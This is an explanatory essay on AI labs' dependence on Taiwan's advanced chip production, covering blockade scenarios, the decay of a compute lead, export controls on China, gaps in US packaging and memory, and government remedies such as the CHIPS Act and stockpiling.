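Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking run from about 60% to 97%, largely because people define "advanced" differently. Bloomberg Economics, in a report published by Insurance Journal (2026), puts the share at 62%, based on 2024 production capacity. An older TrendForce estimate, cited in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, is 68% for processes of 16 nm and smaller and 80% for those that use extreme ultraviolet lithography. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives 92% for 10 nm-class logic chips. The International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* gives more than 90% for "leading-edge" chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's figure of 97%, from January 2026, is slightly exaggerated.

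Some of these figures may also confuse Taiwan's share with TSMC's. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) credits TSMC with more than 90% of the most advanced chips, but TSMC now makes some of these in Arizona. If Arizona provides 10% to 12% of TSMC's advanced supply, as Handel Jones estimates, Taiwan's share is about 80%. Taiwan's share is higher for the newest AI chips, because all of TSMC's 3 nm fabs are there until Phoenix starts making 3 nm chips in 2027.

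TSMC has little spare capacity. Focus Taiwan reported that the company's 3 nm and 5 nm lines were full in the second quarter of 2026.

### What would a blockade or a war do?

Bloomberg Economics modeled both. It assumes that factories using chips cut their output in line with the drop in chip supply.

| First-year fall in GDP | Year-long blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
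| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |

Other estimates are higher. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association paid the consultancy McKinsey to study a loss of Taiwan's chips. In a confidential report, McKinsey forecast that economic output would fall 11% in the United States and 16% in China, according to a New York Times investigation by Mickle, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. The association was seeking subsidies at the time, so it may have welcomed a frightening number. But even the losses in the lower estimates would be worse for the United States than most recessions.

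None of these figures measures AI research, which could suffer more than the economy. Bloomberg assumes a blockade would cut the world's output of advanced electronics by 60%. It also warns that the American stock market relies heavily on optimism about AI, so a crash could be worse than in its model. A lab that depends on investors could then run short of money as well as chips.

Bloomberg considers a war and a total blockade both unlikely for now, and thinks a blockade would probably end in much less than a year. Exports could recover within months if the fabs survived, but otherwise the fabs would have to be rebuilt. TSMC's first Arizona fab, announced in 2020, reached volume production in late 2024 with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan.

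The effect of a partial cut on a lab would depend on who gets the remaining chips. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials imagined that Taiwan's chip exports had halved. The European delegates thought their economies could cope, but the delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get every chip, because Taiwan relies on it for defense. If the United States normally gets three-quarters of new AI chips, roughly its share of the world's AI compute, taking the entire halved supply would leave American labs with a third fewer new chips than usual and labs elsewhere with none.

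### How long would a lead last?

A blockade would stop new chips from arriving, but labs could still train models on the ones already installed. Mickle reports that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips in 2022 to operate for several months. Bloomberg expects chip inventories worldwide to run out within weeks. But these estimates concern companies that need new chips to make phones or cars. Labs don't use up AI chips by running them, so they would decline more slowly.

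A frontier lab would still quickly fall behind its own plans. If a lab triples its compute every year, two-thirds of its chips are less than a year old. Suppose the lab starts with 100 units of compute, deliveries stop, and 10% of its chips fail permanently each year. After one year it has 90 units instead of the planned 300, and after two years 81 instead of 900.

The table adds a rival that has its own fabs and starts with 10 units of compute. It shows what happens if the rival's compute grows by half each year, and if it triples each year. All the numbers are invented.

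| Years after deliveries stop | Lab without new chips | Rival growing 1.5-fold a year | Rival growing 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 90 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 81 | 23 | 90 |
| 3 | 73 | 34 | 270 |
| 4 | 66 | 51 | 810 |
| 5 | 59 | 76 | 2,430 |

If *R* is the lab's initial lead, *g* the rival's yearly growth and *f* the share of chips that fail each year, the rival catches up after

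$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln\left(\frac{g}{1-f}\right)}$$

years. With a tenfold lead and 10% failures, that takes 4.5 years if the rival grows 1.5-fold a year and 1.9 years if it grows threefold.

The rival's growth matters more than the chip failure rate. IBM's reported failure rate of at least 2% a month would remove about 22% of the chips each year if nobody could repair them. The rival would then catch up in 3.6 or 1.7 years, depending on how fast it grows. A six-month blockade would shrink the tenfold lead to between 5.5-fold and 7.8-fold, depending on the rival's growth.

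Better software could extend the lead considerably over a slow-growing rival, but very little over a fast-growing one. Suppose the American lab's software gets 30% more out of its chips each year than the rival's does. The slower-growing rival would then need about nine years to catch up, and the faster-growing one about 2.4 years.

China is the obvious rival, and the slower rate looks more realistic because Huawei's output is small and a war would hurt Chinese chipmakers too. Bloomberg estimates that Chinese factories would be about 30% short of chips even if China kept its own chips at home. Chinese labs would also lose Nvidia's chips, which they still use for much of their training.

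A lab's research compute could shrink faster than its total compute, because the lab also needs chips to serve customers. It could turn customers away to keep running experiments, but it would lose revenue just when investors were nervous. Labs that rent compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, could lose out to companies that own their chips, such as Google, if datacenter companies kept more chips for themselves.

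### What export controls did to Chinese labs

The closest real example of a cutoff is the American restriction on China's chip supply. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the slower H800. The department restricted that chip a year later, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024.

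The US government then changed direction several times. In April 2025 it began requiring a license to export the H20 to China. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, Nvidia said it would get those licenses. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a far better chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case.

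The controls left Chinese labs with worse chips but didn't stop deliveries. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, five times the number of Ascend 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made. Smugglers probably added tens of thousands of better chips. The controls on equipment did more lasting damage, because they left SMIC with low yields and made it more expensive for China to replace the chips it couldn't buy. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese hardware to stay at least a generation behind for the next few years, putting Chinese labs at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

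Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the frontier. DeepSeek's engineers became very good at getting more out of slower chips, so lost access doesn't seem to have eroded their skills, though it did limit what they could do. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Nobody can tell how good DeepSeek's models would have been without the export controls, since no similar Chinese lab escaped them.

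American labs would lose their chip supply more suddenly than Chinese labs did and have fewer ways around it. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia because TSMC was still making them for everyone else. If Taiwan stopped exporting, there would be few new chips to rent anywhere. But American labs would start with far more compute than Chinese labs had in 2022.

The controls also encouraged China to build its own chip supply. Blablová and Rahman put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 90% before the controls, and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that it had dropped to 50%. Huang had a reason to emphasize the drop because he wanted looser controls, but Huawei's sales did grow. A cutoff from Taiwan would presumably push American companies toward Intel in the same way, but the new supply would arrive several years too late for labs that needed chips immediately.

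### Could American fabs replace Taiwan's?

Arizona already makes more AI-ready silicon than its small share suggests. Jones puts TSMC's Phoenix fab at about 30,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds roughly 60 of the large dies used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If 70% are usable (an invented figure), each wafer yields 42 dies, enough for 21 two-die chips. That is 630,000 chips a month, or about 7.6 million a year, compared with the 5.9 million AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. So if the government ordered the fab to drop Apple's chips and make only Blackwell dies, Phoenix might supply as many as Nvidia needs.

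But Arizona can't yet finish these chips. In July 2026 Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reported that TSMC had made some of the first dies for Nvidia's GB300 systems in Phoenix. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, explains that TSMC still has to send them back to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Foxconn and Wistron can then assemble servers in Texas, but a blockade would stop the dies from travelling to Taiwan and back.

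TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona is still years away, but the company has a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing in the state from Amkor, an American company, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026). In 2025 Amkor said it expected its new Arizona plant to begin production in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia would have to adapt any chip designed for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, before Intel could package it.

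Memory is another gap, because most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. Even the US company Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan and is still building new fabs in Idaho. A war over Taiwan would probably disrupt Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that such a war would shrink South Korea's economy by 23% and Japan's by 14.7%.

The fabs also need foreign machines and materials. According to the OECD, any process of 5 nm or smaller requires extreme ultraviolet lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. ASML could still ship to Arizona if China blockaded Taiwan, so this dependence is much safer than relying on packaging in Taiwan. But a fab needs spare parts and service as long as it runs, as well as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, which comes mostly from Japan. China would probably stop exporting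 critical minerals in a war, and Bloomberg's estimate for the United States excludes this.

Intel's 18A gives the United States an advanced chipmaking process outside Taiwan. A chip designed for TSMC would have to be redesigned for 18A because Intel's design rules are different. Redesigning and testing a large AI chip could easily take more than a year, so Intel would help only a designer that had started before the crisis.

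### A shortage without a war

Supply can also tighten while every factory keeps running. The current shortage of high-bandwidth memory began when AI companies ordered more than the three suppliers could make, and new factories take years to build.

The companies that pay most have taken memory away from other buyers. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that rising component prices were hurting demand for consumer products, while AI-related demand remained "extremely robust" (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). Even Nvidia was trimming the memory in its Vera Rubin systems because memory could take up 29% of the cost of each rack, according to the technology site that published Saleem's article.

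Having an American supplier didn't protect American buyers from this shortage. Micron sells to whoever pays its price, just as Samsung does. A new memory fab would ease the shortage by adding supply, but it would help almost as much in South Korea as in Idaho. For a small lab with little money, a global shortage may be a more likely danger than a blockade, and moving factories closer wouldn't remove that danger.

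### What governments and companies are doing

American officials have tried to move chipmaking to the United States since 2021. In July 2023 the directors of the CIA and national intelligence warned the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China might move on Taiwan by 2027. Tim Cook of Apple said afterward that he slept "with one eye open". Yet the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, according to Mickle. These chips cost over 25% more and were a generation behind the best made in Taiwan.

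| Remedy | Cost | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | About $50 billion in public subsidies | Since late 2024, when TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production | Intel and Samsung couldn't find enough customers and lost $2.3 billion of their grants |
| TSMC's Arizona complex | $365 billion pledged by the company | 3 nm chips in late 2027, 2 nm and 1.6 nm by 2028, and TSMC's own packaging by 2029 | Chips still need packaging in Taiwan |
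| Trade deal with Taiwan, January 2026 | $250 billion of company investment and $250 billion of Taiwanese government credit | Mostly after 2028 | Companies can slow down if demand falls |
| Production in allied countries | Paid for mostly by companies, with some subsidies | Samsung's Korean fabs run now, and TSMC plans a 3 nm fab in Japan | Both countries are close to any war over Taiwan |
| Stockpiles | About $40 billion per million AI chips at $40,000 each | At once | Chips go out of date within a few years |

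TSMC's pledge has grown much faster than its factories. The pledge was $165 billion at the start of 2026. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the company added $100 billion in July and that Wei announced another $100 billion at the groundbreaking on December 4. *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the White House's total of $365 billion. Only one fab was in production by the groundbreaking. Focus Taiwan reported in April that builders had finished the second, and Chen reported in July that the site for the fourth was being prepared.

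In early 2025 Wei promised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick four additional chip factories by 2028. That date now looks out of reach. When an analyst asked about the schedule in July 2026, Wei said it would depend on the market. TSMC is also building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, so the island could stay dominant even if every Arizona fab opens on time.

The Trump administration relied more on threats than on subsidies. Lutnick told chip executives in September 2025 that companies should buy half of their chips from American plants or pay a 100% tariff. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a trade agreement that lets Taiwanese companies avoid some tariffs if they plan to produce in the United States. Tariffs cost the government nothing up front, but chip buyers, including AI labs, may pay for them.

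The higher cost of American fabs should matter less for AI chips than for most products. Memory made up about two-thirds of what AI chip designers spent on components in 2025. If logic dies made up all of the remaining third and cost 25% more, component costs would rise by about 8%. Nvidia's prices are also far above its component costs, so it could absorb an increase more easily than a phone maker with thin margins.

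Stockpiling is the only remedy that could work immediately. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the American controls, and this has helped them keep making AI chips since. But American companies would rather install finished AI chips than store them, because a stored chip earns no money. In the earlier example, doubling the lab's installed compute would delay the slower rival by about 16 months and the faster one by seven, but the lab would have to buy as many chips as it already has. Spare parts cost less. If they cut the yearly loss of chips from 10% to 5%, the lab would keep its lead over the slower rival for six more months, but over the faster one for only one more.

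### Is the money going to the wrong place?

Market share is a poor measure of American spending on chip plants, because in a blockade the number of chips American factories could finish would matter more to a lab than their share of world output. The United States is on track to spend $200 billion on plants through 2030, enough to raise its capacity by 50%, Mickle reports. Critics can point out that its share of world production would still be about 10%, as it was in 2020, because other countries are building too. The Stimson Center expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future because of its cluster of suppliers and skilled workers, but it doesn't regard the American effort as misguided.

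The subsidies also have to prevent a lot of damage to pay for themselves as insurance. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cut American GDP by 3.2%, or about $1 trillion. If we assume, for illustration, a 1% chance of a blockade each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The CHIPS Act costs $5 billion a year when spread over ten years, so the new fabs would have to prevent half of that loss. They can't do that while the most valuable chips still need packaging in Taiwan. If the chance were 5%, preventing a tenth of the loss would be enough, so people who disagree about the subsidies may be disagreeing about China's intentions.

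Private companies probably spend too little on this kind of insurance. American Affairs compares a second source of advanced chips to a public good. Nvidia or Qualcomm might pay extra to have Samsung make some of their chips, but their competitors would also benefit from a safer and cheaper supply. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told the Times that executives see little point in acting alone, since a crisis would hurt all their competitors too. This is a good argument for public money, but it doesn't help decide which factories should get it.

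For frontier AI, the strongest complaint about investment in US chipmaking is that most of the money goes to logic fabs. Packaging and memory limited the number of AI chips in 2025 more than logic did. TSMC's Phoenix plant may already make enough 4 nm wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so another logic fab would add little protection until someone can package the dies nearby. Amkor estimates that its Arizona packaging project will cost $7 billion, about 2% of TSMC's pledge. Opening that plant a year earlier would probably do more to keep American labs supplied in a 2027 crisis than a sixth or seventh fab planned for the 2030s.
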